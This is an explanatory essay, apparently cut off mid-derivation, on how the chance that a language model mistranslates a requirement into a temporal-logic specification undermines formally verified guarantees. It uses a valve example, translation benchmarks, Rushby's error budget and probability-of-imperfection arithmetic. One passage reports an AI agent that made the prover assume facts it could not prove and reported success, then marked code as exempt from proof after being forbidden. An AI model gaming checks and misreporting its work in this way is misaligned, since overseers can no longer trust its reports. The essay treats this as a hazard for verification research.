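# How doubt about a machine-translated specification carries over to a formal guarantee

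## What a verified guarantee says and how a translated specification can spoil it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system behaves as it should. A proof covers every possible run of the system, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Engineers therefore use formal verification in aircraft software, operating systems, compilers and embedded controllers, where even a very rare fault can be unacceptable.

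A proof needs an exact statement to prove, but people describe what they want in ordinary sentences, so someone has to translate those sentences into formulas. Specialists used to do this, and language models now do some of it. If a formula does not mean what the original sentence meant, the system can do the wrong thing even when the proof is flawless.

The *requirement* states in ordinary language what its authors want from the system. The *translator* is the language model that turns the requirement into the *specification*, the formal statement against which engineers prove the system. Engineers also build a *model*, a mathematical description of the states the system can be in and the steps it can take between them. The *proof* establishes that every run of the model satisfies the specification. People then use the proof to support the *guarantee*, which is a claim about the real system,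 such as that a particular valve in a particular plant will stay shut.

The proof shows only that the model satisfies the specification. The real system may differ from its model, so verification of this kind is, in the words of Katoen's lecture *Quest for correctness*, "only as good as the model of the system". The model and the specification therefore both belong to the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not check. A specification whose meaning differs from what its writers intended is a *misstatement*. For now, suppose that everything in the trusted base except the specification is sound.

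### A valve and three formulas

The usual language for specifications about behaviour over time is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false of a run, and a run is an endless sequence of states. For a valve with a leak alarm, three basic statements are enough to describe a state: *alarm* (the alarm is sounding), *closed* (the valve is shut) and *reset* (an operator is resetting it). The arrow → means "if ... then". Four operators bring in time:

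- G p (always): p holds now and at every later state.
- F p (eventually): p holds now or at some later state.
- p U q (until): q holds now or at some later state, and p holds at every state before that.
- p W q (weak until): the same as U, except that q may never come, in which case p holds for ever.

p U q is equivalent to p W q together with F q. The difference between U and W is easy to miss in English, where "wait here until I get back" leaves open what happens if I never do.

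Take the requirement "after a leak alarm the valve stays closed until an operator resets it". The formula its authors want is

G(alarm → (closed W reset)).

At every moment, if the alarm is sounding, the valve is closed and stays closed until a reset; if no reset ever comes, it stays closed forever. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of ready-made formulas for common kinds of requirement, gives a formula of this form for "P is true after Q until R", with the added condition that R does not already hold when Q does. For simplicity, we assume here that an alarm and a reset never coincide and that the valve closes instantly.

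A translator could produce G(alarm → F closed) instead. This has the same shape as the catalogue's standard formula for a response to an event, but it omits "stays", so a valve that shuts and reopens a second later satisfies it. Or the translator could produce G(alarm → (closed U reset)), which looks like the most literal rendering because the requirement contains the word "until". This formula also requires that a reset occur. If the valve shuts and stays shut but is never reset, the formula is false even though the valve has behaved correctly.

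| After the alarm | closed W reset (intended) | F closed (too weak) | closed U reset (too strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve shuts and stays shut until a reset | true | true | true |
| Valve shuts and stays shut; nobody ever resets it | true | true | false |
| Valve shuts, then reopens before any reset | false | true | false |
| Valve never shuts | false | false | false |

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on translating instructions for robots, defines a formula as equivalent to an instruction if every plan that satisfies the formula also satisfies the instruction, and vice versa. In the table, the too-weak formula breaks the first half of that condition and the too-strong formula breaks the second.

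Suppose a controller shuts the valve at the alarm and opens it again ten minutes later on a timer. A model checker, a program that searches the model for a run that violates the formula, will find no violation of G(alarm → F closed), so the proof is valid even though the controller is dangerous. Now suppose a controller latches the valve shut until a reset. Engineers can prove that it satisfies the intended formula. They cannot prove the too-strong formula from the controller alone, because nothing in the controller makes a person reset the valve. They can prove it if they add to the model an assumption that an operator always resets the valve eventually. They may well add this assumption, since the model checker will have returned a run in which nobody resets the valve, and that looks like a gap in the model.

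All three proofs are valid, since each shows that every run of the model satisfies its formula. The requirement appears in none of them, so rechecking them would never reveal that a formula differs from it. But the operator learns something different from each proof. With a proof of the intended formula, the operator can leave the building knowing that the valve will not open without a reset. A proof of the too-weak formula supports only the belief that the valve will shut at some point, possibly an hour into the leak and possibly for a second. A proof of the too-strong formula supports the belief that the valve stays shut until a reset and that a reset will come, but the part about the reset rests on an assumption about staff. The exact wording of that assumption matters, because if the engineers wrote "within an hour", a controller that reopens the valve after two hours without a reset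 would pass, and the theorem would not cover a night when nobody comes.

### How language models write the formulas

People are not especially good at translating English into LTL. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had met LTL before. The researchers got 28% of their translations wrong, and the students got 47% wrong in each of two years. When reading formulas, about half of one class took U for W, the same confusion as between the too-strong valve formula and the intended one. The study was prompted by a research talk whose short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that the speaker and most of the audience seem to have missed.

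Language models offer a cheaper way to turn requirements into formulas. In the simplest setup, an engineer gives the model a requirement and a couple of worked examples, and the model returns a formula, a list of what its symbols stand for and often an explanation. Other systems divide the task into steps. Sundarsingh and colleagues have a model build the formula one symbol at a time, and the system turns to a second model and then a person when the first model's choice is too uncertain. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) have the model sort the requirement into a tree of conditions and relations, and fixed rules then assemble the formula from that tree.

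In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested the simple set-up with six models on 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts each, and graded the 450 formulas by hand. The success rate on a single attempt ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Roughly a quarter of all the formulas were wrong. Only two of the errors were syntax errors, while 23 formulas could be true even when the system violated the requirement. The sample is small and newer models have come out since, so the rates deserve less weight than the kinds of mistake.

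In one of those mistakes, the requirement was that a system should permit manual override except under two conditions, known as EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini wrote a plausible formula meaning that at all times, if automatic mode is active and neither condition holds, then override is permitted in the next state. But an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, as it is here under EMCON, so a system that permits override throughout EMCON still satisfies the formula. Across the six models, only 17% of attempts at this requirement were right, although it is short and has no obvious trap.

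A well-formed formula can still be wrong, because a parser can check a formula against the written grammar of LTL but nothing comparable exists for checking its meaning. Ma and colleagues call the resulting errors "silent failures". Their own system produced grammatical formulas for all of a set of aerospace requirements, but only 88.4% were correct. When they simply asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, to translate 112 such requirements, it identified 98.5% of the basic statements but got only 49 formulas right, because it often combined the statements wrongly.

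Even the reference formula used to judge a translation can be disputed. One of the aerospace requirements sets a rule for combining readings from two navigation modules "unless" the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. Ma and colleagues fault GPT-4o for leaving out the "until", which their reference formula includes as U. On the standard reading of U, a flight on which both modules keep working and GPS never returns would violate that formula, which is the same problem as with the too-strong valve formula. The engineers may have meant that one of those events must happen, but the English sentence does not settle it.

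Liu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), whose system *VeriTrans* translates into a simpler logic without time, accept that several logically distinct formulas may plausibly fit one description. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, more formally treat a user's intent as a set of acceptable programs, and note that nobody can directly test whether a given program belongs to it. Someone who asks for a file at a certain path may have firm views on who should own it but never mention them. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct, which makes checking specifications the central bottleneck.

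The problem also occurs outside LTL. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of safety methods for AI agents by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), traces false assurance to translators whose output is usually grammatical but often wrong. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of translations into a language for describing planning problems were correct. The survey gives most of its main claims the lowest grade of certainty, so these figures may not hold in other settings.

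### The question

An engineer has a valid proof that a system meets a specification. A language model wrote the specification, and there is a probability q that it misstates the intended requirement. How confident should the engineer be in the guarantee?

*Confidence* here means an assessor's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as the probability that the claim is true. *Doubt* is one minus that probability. Two assessors with different evidence can reasonably have different confidence in the same claim about a valve, because confidence describes their belief and is not a measurement of the valve.

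*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012), which deals with protection systems of the sort found in nuclear plants, makes a useful distinction between uncertainty in the world and uncertainty about the world. Even if you know a coin is fair, you cannot predict how it will land, and no study of the coin will change that. This is uncertainty in the world. Not knowing whether the coin is fair is uncertainty about the world, which you can reduce by tossing the coin many times and counting the results.

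A translator's output is partly random, so two requests for the valve formula may produce different results, and over many requests some fraction will be wrong. Once the engineer has a particular formula, it either matches the requirement or doesn't, and any remaining doubt comes from the engineer's ignorance rather than from chance. The engineer can reduce that ignorance by reading the formula closely, trying it on a few imagined runs or asking the people who wrote the requirement what they meant.

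The number most often available is a frequency, and it is not obvious which frequency applies. In Newcomb and Ochoa's results, 97% of attempts at a simple "until" requirement succeeded, against 17% for the override and about 75% overall. The override requirement also looked simple, so it is not clear that the "until" figure should guide belief about the valve, though it seems the natural choice. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCP-NL2TL* that benchmark accuracy describes average performance and does not settle whether to trust an individual translation.

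The probability of a misstatement, q, does not by itself determine how confident we should be in the guarantee. Our confidence would be 1 − q if a misstatement always made the guarantee false and nothing else ever did. But a misstatement only removes the proof's support for the guarantee, which may still be true. For example, a controller that latches the valve shut keeps it shut even if the only thing anyone has proved about it is the too-weak formula.

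There are four main views about what to do instead. The first, which builds on Littlewood and Rushby, is that an assessor should estimate the probability that the specification is wrong and carry it through to the final claim. The second, drawn from *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), is that a possible misstatement is an objection that the people arguing for the system must answer before anyone gives a number. Third, Wang and colleagues and Sundarsingh and colleagues would calibrate the translator on examples with known answers, to hold its errors to a chosen rate, and have it abstain or ask for help when it is too unsure. Fourth, a sceptic would refuse to give a number at all because, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports, it is difficult to find robust probabilities for the lowest-level claims in a safety argument.

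## What has to be trusted when a language model writes the specification

In the valve example, only the specification could be wrong. An operator at a real plant depends on at least five things that the proof does not establish.

| What has to be right | How it could fail for the valve | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement | The authors ask for a valve that stays shut until a reset, when safety calls for one that stays shut until the gas has cleared | Hazard analysis, accident records, review by people who run the plant |
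| The specification | The formula allows the valve to reopen after a second | Close reading, trying the formula on sample runs, proving things that ought to follow from it |
| Assumptions about the environment | The engineers assume that an operator always comes, and one night nobody does | Staffing records, sensor tests, monitoring in operation |
| The match between the model and the running code | The model shuts the valve at once, but the real controller waits for a network message that never arrives | Tests on the actual hardware, a verified compiler |
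| The proof checker | A bug lets the checker accept a proof of a false theorem | A small checker, several independent checkers, a checker with its own proof of soundness |

Evidence for one row of the table does little to support the others. A thousand hours of tests on the real controller will not reveal that the requirement names the wrong danger, and a flawless proof checker does not help if nobody comes when needed.

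*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) lists what the proofs leave open for a collection of security software that AI agents specified, wrote and verified. The prover discharged all 49,280 proof obligations. The list begins with the specification, which an agent wrote and a person reviewed, and also includes the compiler, the operating system's random numbers and the test data.

Two of the bugs got past the proofs because nobody had written a formula that would have caught them, not because a formula was mistranslated. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, an agent swapped two fields when deriving the session keys. The opening handshake appeared to work, and the error showed only when the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. In an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, an agent wrote an encoder that was right only for the smallest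 parameter set, and official test values for the larger sets exposed the error. For both modules, the agents had proved only that the code never hits a run-time error such as an overflow.

### Rushby's hazards and his ranking

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, sorted the hazards to formal verification into three kinds: wrong requirements, wrong or incomplete formalization, and unsound tools. He wanted to help an assessor judge the *probability of imperfection*, the probability that a system could ever fail in operation, where failure is judged against what people really wanted from the system.

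He divides the formalization hazard into three subcases. The specification may be inconsistent. It may be "just plain wrong", meaning consistent but unfaithful to the requirements, the design or the assumptions. Or the formal work may have gaps, as when two tools interpret the same notation differently, or when the proofs cover only a design and someone then writes the C code by hand.

A contradiction among the assumptions is more dangerous than one among the requirements on the program. Suppose the engineers assume that a reset follows every alarm, but a second assumption, meant to describe the night shift, rules out resets altogether. No run containing an alarm satisfies both, so the model checker has no alarms to examine and will pass any formula about what the valve does after one, even a formula that says the valve opens. If the requirements contradict each other, no program can meet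 them and the proof fails. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software, had a contradiction of this second kind between two specifications for a function that decodes characters. Software can look for both kinds because it only has to compare formulas with each other. Rushby therefore takes inconsistency off the list, provided the engineers exhibit a model that satisfies their axioms.

Rushby ranks wrong formalization first among the remaining sources of doubt, gaps second and unsound tools last. He bases the order on personal experience, though he also divides a numerical budget for doubt among the same three sources. When other researchers mechanically analyzed a number of specifications in the Z notation, they found flaws in most of them. Colleagues had also found flaws in Rushby's own specifications, but none invalidated the theorems he had claimed. Every major verification system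 had had bugs, but he knew of no false theorem that had gone undetected and been used elsewhere.

### Where auditors found the bugs

The best-known study of where verified software fails is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). It examined three research prototypes that keep data consistent across several machines and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none.

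Specification errors come last on these counts, but that is weak evidence against Rushby's ranking, because a crash is much easier to notice than a weak formula. Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang, while neither specification bug made the existing code misbehave. One of the two specifications failed to require that a repeated request take effect only once. To show this, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that discards duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. The system's developers agreed that the specification lacked this property, but said that "linearizability", the standard the system was meant to meet, did not include it as they understood the term, so even experts disagreed about whether the specification was misstated.

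Some of the shim bugs could also count as formalization errors, since Rushby's category includes assumptions. In one system, the algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can drop or duplicate packets.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a newer audit, found a similar split among 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specification and proof code. One of the four concerns a decompression step in ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys. The step divides by a power of two and rounds to the nearest whole number, so it should add half the divisor before dividing. The formal specification always added 1,664, a constant that belongs to the compression step. With a divisor of 2, it therefore turned 0 into 832, where the standard gives 0.

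The running code did the sum correctly. The proof linking the code to the specification would have failed if anyone had run it, because correct code cannot satisfy a wrong formula. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), the build process accepted that proof without checking it. Symbolic Software is Kobeissi's firm and is in open dispute with the library's developers, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

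The developers give a similar account of where bugs tend to be. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports that in nine years of HACL*, an older verified library, the team twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the unverified C code around it. The same article says that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, a claim Symbolic Software contested the same day. Translating the source code into a formal model may also introduce errors. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, reports cases in which hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code for a prover, changes the code's meaning.

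Verification seems to work where people apply it. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an AI agent ran 105 million randomized tests on lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and verified. The tests found no memory faults in the program's own code, but they did find an overflow in the underlying Lean runtime and a crash in a file parser that nobody had verified. One of lean-zip's main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but it would also hold for a program that did not compress files.

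In Fonseca's systems and in HACL*, specialists wrote the specifications. Models seem to do worse. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether models can fix reported software faults and prove the fixes correct. It reports that an adversarial audit rejected between a third and a half of the specifications when models were asked to write them, and close to two thirds when models did the whole job. Models also ran the audit, so some rejections may be false alarms.

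*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation, gives examples of such errors. One specification requires decryption where it should require encryption. Another requires the smallest prime instead of the largest. A third is impossible to satisfy, so any attempt at a proof would expose it, but a programmer could implement the first and prove the result correct. If such errors are as common as *SWE-Proof* suggests, Rushby's reason for putting formalization first is stronger for translators than it was for him.

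### Requirements that the translator completes

Rushby leaves wrong requirements out of his sum, even though he thinks they are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. He expected formal verification to be used for small monitors and backup systems, whose requirements come straight from the *safety case*, the structured argument that the whole system is safe. An error there would discredit the entire system and its certification, so he counts doubt about the requirements against the safety case and not against the verification.

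This works only if the requirement is complete before anyone formalizes it. The valve requirement leaves open whether a reset must ever come and whether "closed" refers to the command sent to the valve or its measured position. A translator has to settle both questions to write a formula, and it can do so without reporting its choices.

If the language model picks the wrong reading of an ambiguous sentence, the safety case still contains no error, because it never addressed the point. The formula is arguably faithful too, since it matches one fair reading of the sentence. The mistake can therefore be left out of both the count of errors in the safety case and the count of errors in translation.

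So the exclusion still holds only for matters that the safety case decided. Any choice the translator made on its own belongs with formalization error, inside the sum. Rushby's definition supports this, because it requires a perfect system to have the right requirements as well as to be correct relative to the stated ones. Human specialists have always filled gaps too, but they can ask the plant's engineers about a gap they notice, while a translator working through a batch of requirements may have no one to ask. Engineers could restore the old division of labour by having the translator list its choices and sending the list to the people responsible for the safety case. A choice they approve becomes a requirement, and if it is wrong, the fault is in the safety case.

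### How a prover leaves the trusted base

Rushby describes two ways to avoid trusting most of a theorem prover, which is often a larger and more complicated program than anything it verifies. One is to pass every proof step through a kernel, a small piece of code that implements a few primitive rules of logic. The kernel of the prover HOL Light is about 400 lines long and has been proved sound using a strengthened version of HOL Light. The other way is to have the prover log its reasoning and have a separate, simpler program check the log.

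The trusted base includes the kernel but not the program that searches for a proof. The search can be unreliable because the kernel rejects any bad step, so a language model's wrong guesses waste only computing time.

Kernels have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a 2026 spike in bugs found in the kernel of Lean, a widely used prover, and in other checkers for its proofs, as AI models became good at finding them. The Lean community responded with more independent checkers and with checkers that have been proved sound. Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit such a bug without being told to, so unsound tools probably still belong at the bottom of the ranking.

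One of Philipp's agents, unable to prove certain facts, inserted commands that made the prover assume them and then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent marked code in many places as exempt from proof. The kernel cannot prevent either workaround, so someone has to check which assumptions a theorem rests on and which code it covers.

### Why the translator stays

To remove the translator from the trusted base in the same way, engineers would need a small program that confirms that the requirement and the formula mean the same thing. A kernel can check a proof because the theorem and the proof are both formal, and fixed rules determine whether the proof establishes the theorem. The intended meaning of the valve requirement is not formal, and no rules connect it to a formula. If someone formalized it so that a program could make the comparison, that new formula would itself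 be a translation, open to the same doubt.

*SWE-Proof* reaches the same limit in practice. Its mechanical checks can show that a specification is consistent and true of the code on every input tried. It lists four properties that resist mechanical checking, including whether the specification agrees with what the original report asked for. For these it relies on an adversarial audit, which can show only that a particular attacker with a particular budget failed to break the specification.

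Having an engineer read each formula helps, since a person may notice something the model missed. But the guarantee then depends on the engineer reading the formula correctly, and people also confuse U with W.

Another check is to compare two translations. It is fully formal, because a program can decide whether two LTL formulas are equivalent. If the formulas differ, at least one is wrong or the requirement is ambiguous. If they agree, both may still be wrong, because the translators may have made the same mistake. For example, two models that each translate "until" as U will agree on the too-strong valve formula. The guarantee now depends on the translators not misreading the requirement in the same way.

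*Vero* provides some indirect evidence on whether AI agents miss the same faults. Two agents from different companies searched its specifications for faults. One found 33 and the other found 30, including 25 that both found, for a total of 38. If the agents missed faults independently, the usual estimate of the true total is 33 × 30 ÷ 25, or about 40, which leaves roughly two that both missed. If they tend to miss the same faults, the true total is higher, but these counts can't be used to work out how much higher.

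### A proof nobody has to read

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. It states that every zero of the function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½.

Nobody has to trust those lines. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof, working from an inert export so malicious code hidden in the source could not interfere. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the theorem rests only on Lean's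 three standard axioms, so no difficult step was added as an extra axiom.

People have to trust the statement and its definitions. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the code, two files out of 175,187 contain everything the release claims to prove. The formal statement of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported this statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.

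A short statement can still be wrong. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version that Lean accepts as well-formed. But that version is false because it allows any of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Other statements are long. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand what an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups establishes. According to Xena, nobody is known to claim that they have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

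Anthropic asked the blog's author to examine a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took a borrowed 96-core machine to compile. Checking a long list of definitions requires people who know the subject, however much computing power is available.

There is much less reason to trust the formulas in a safety case than a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists have agreed for generations on what the hypothesis means, and its definitions belong to a library that many other people use. Rushby points out that such shared theories benefit from a broad social process of checking. A plant's safety case might contain hundreds of formulas that a model translated last month and that only one or two engineers have read. Nobody outside the project has a reason to build on them, so outsiders are unlikely to find mistakes. Their symbols also refer to physical things, so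 *closed* means only what a particular sensor, wired in a particular way, reports. A kernel that could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could also check the plant's proofs, but someone would still have to vouch for every formula.

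## The view that specification error should be given a probability and carried through

Safety requirements for large systems often take the form of a probability. For airliners, US guidance calls for catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of all the aircraft of one type. Rushby turns this into a number by considering a hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each of ten subsystems could fail catastrophically in ten ways, each of those hundred failures must have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

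It is hard to see what evidence could support a software failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing it by testing could take 114,000 years, so certifiers ask instead for work that ought to make the software correct. DO-178B, a set of guidelines for aircraft software, listed 65 objectives at its second-highest level and 66 at its highest. The tolerable failure rate drops from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per hour between the two levels, and Rushby asks how the one added objective, a stricter standard of test coverage, could account for that drop.

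The statistician Bev Littlewood proposed, and developed with Rushby, the idea that assurance work, including formal proof, raises the probability that software has no dangerous fault at all. That probability can be included in the risk calculation for the whole system, along with the failure rates of pumps and sensors. The chance that the specification is wrong belongs in the same calculation, because leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero.

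### Perfection and correctness

Software is correct if it matches its specification. Littlewood and Rushby call software *perfect* only if it will never fail, where failure is judged against what the safety case should have required, even if that differs from the documented requirements.

The controller that reopens the valve after ten minutes therefore satisfies G(alarm → F closed) but is not perfect. The latching controller may be perfect whichever formula the engineers used. A misstated specification makes an imperfect controller more likely, but not certain.

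Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, use an urn to explain how a program that is either perfect or not can have a probability of imperfection. The urn holds every program that similar teams might have written for the same problem with the same methods, and building the software amounts to drawing one. The probability of imperfection is the chance of drawing a faulty program. When a language model writes the specification, the urn also contains programs that engineers verified against the wrong formula.

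### From imperfection to failure

A *demand* is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as a gas leak. By the law of total probability, the chance that software fails on a randomly chosen demand is

P(failure) = P(fails if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect).

Perfect software never fails, so the first product is zero. That leaves

P(failure) = P(fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect).

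The first factor can't be more than 1, so

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect).

The last step assumes that imperfect software fails on every demand. This is very pessimistic, but it leaves the assessor with only one number to estimate.

The derivation would not work if "perfect" were replaced with "has a valid proof". Software with a valid proof can still fail if its specification is wrong, so the first product would no longer be zero. Littlewood and Rushby therefore use a valid proof as evidence of perfection, not as a substitute for it.

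Bertolino and Strigini (1998) point out in *Assessing the risk due to software faults* that the bound also holds over any length of operation. They consider a flight-critical system on 400 airliners that each make 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights. If the system fails on one flight in ten million, the chance that the fleet never has a failure is only about 70%. If instead there is a 90% chance that the software is perfect, the chance that the fleet never has a failure is at least 90%, however many flights it makes.

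Perfection may be too strict a standard, since a formula can be wrong about a case that will almost never arise. Zhao and colleagues therefore call software *quasi-perfect* if its chance of failure on a demand is below some tiny number ε. For a reactor protection system with 100 expected demands in its lifetime, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives about a 99% chance of no failures. The bound for a single program then becomes ε plus the probability that it is not quasi-perfect.

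### Adding the chance of a wrong formula

Suppose a proof, together with data on the hardware, shows that the valve system fails on only one leak in a billion, provided that the formula is right. Let q be the probability that the formula is wrong, setting aside for now that a successful proof is itself some evidence about q. Let h be the probability that the system fails on a given leak if the formula is wrong. Then

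P(failure) = 10⁻⁹ × (1 − q) + h × q.

With q at 10⁻³, the result depends almost entirely on h:

| If the formula is wrong | h | P(failure) on a given leak |
|---|---|---|
| The system fails on every leak | 1 | about 10⁻³ |
| One misstatement in ten is harmful, and the system then fails on one leak in ten | 10⁻² | about 10⁻⁵ |
| One misstatement in a thousand is harmful, and the system then fails on one leak in a thousand | 10⁻⁶ | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

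The proof's 10⁻⁹ matters only in the last row, where nearly all misstatements are harmless and the rest rarely cause trouble. In the first two rows, engineers could improve the 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² without making the operator any safer, so they would do better to spend the time rereading the formula. This is a practical reason to estimate the probability of specification error, even roughly.

These figures apply to one leak, and an assessor should not simply scale them up to a lifetime. Suppose again that q is 10⁻³, and that a wrong formula makes the system fail on 1% of leaks. The average chance of failure is then about 10⁻⁵ per leak. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 leaks would be about 1%. But every leak depends on the same formula. In 999 cases out of 1,000 it is right and there is almost no risk, and in the remaining case at least one failure is nearly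 certain, so the real chance is about 0.1%. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, warn that the chance of surviving many demands is not a simple function of the average chance of failing on one.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg 2008) applies the same formula to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk, with the safety of particle colliders as its test case. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance given that the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. To show that a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is plausible, the paper cites an estimate that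 journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones.

One objection is that a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that the risk can fall very little below one in a billion, so almost any other value would be higher. This reply also applies to a verified system with a promised failure rate of 10⁻⁹, but not to one with a promised rate of 10%, where a wrong formula could move the risk either way.

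An assessor can also spread the probability over several formulas. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems, allows a guarantee to rest on a probability distribution over specifications. For the valve, engineers might put 90% on the W formula, 9% on the U formula and 1% on readings that nobody has written down. If they can prove that the controller satisfies both formulas, only the last 1% remains as doubt about the specification. But the latching controller satisfies the U formula only if someone always resets the valve, so the engineers would have to justify that assumption or count the 9% as doubt too.

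### Rushby's budget

Rushby considers a verified component that needs a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴. He thinks an assessor could reasonably assign about 10⁻⁴ to errors in the formal statements, a similar figure to gaps in the analysis, and 10⁻⁵ or less to faulty tools. These estimates add up to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, roughly twice the required figure, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

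He bases the figure for formal statements on what he calls challenges. Engineers try to prove things that should follow from the specification, check that false conjectures produce counterexamples, and run the specification on test cases where they can. For the valve, an engineer might ask whether the formula rules out a run in which the valve reopens before a reset, and whether it allows a run in which the valve stays shut and nobody ever resets it. G(alarm → F closed) fails the first challenge because it allows the valve to reopen before a reset. The U formula fails the second because it rules out the run with no reset.

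Rushby believes that 10⁻⁴ is attainable if the challenges are careful and comprehensive enough. This is an expert's judgement, not a measured error rate, and he had in mind human specialists working on small monitors and backup systems. Littlewood and Rushby are more cautious, regarding values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ as credible for the probability of imperfection. They use 10⁻² in their worked example because nobody yet had experience of assessing this probability.

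Language models start from a much higher error rate. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated random formulas, some of them very complex, put them into English and asked five models to translate them back. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, got about 69% right when the prompt included examples, and accuracy fell as the formulas got larger. On an earlier benchmark built from 43 templates, reported accuracy was 95% to 100%. Newer models may do better, and most safety requirements are simpler than a random formula.

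Rushby's figure applies to a formula that has survived the challenges, so these error rates do not refute it. But they do show how effective the challenges would have to be. If 31% of formulas are wrong at first and the challenges never reject a correct one, they could let through only about one wrong formula in 4,500 to bring the error rate among the surviving formulas down to 10⁻⁴. If only 5% are wrong at first, they could let through about one in 500.

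Some of this checking can be automated. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one model translates the formal statement back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model judges whether the translation and the requirement express the same guarantee. Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to translate the formula back into English, then ask the user to confirm the result. Their rules render U as "holds until", so the too-strong valve formula would become something like "always, if the alarm holds, then closed holds until reset holds". Whoever wrote the valve requirement would probably approve that sentence, because it repeats "until", the ambiguous word that caused the mistake.

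### Two channels

Rushby's 10⁻⁴ may look too weak for a system that needs 10⁻⁸ or better. The usual remedy is to add a second, independent channel. Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so it was allowed to fail on up to one demand in a thousand. The backup is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults.

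With two ordinary programs, an assessor can't multiply the two failure probabilities to get the probability that both fail. Some demands are harder than others, so if one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and Rushby showed that multiplication is valid if one of the two numbers is a probability of imperfection. Here p_A is the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, and p_B is the probability that the simple, verified channel, B, is imperfect.

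1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. Then P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
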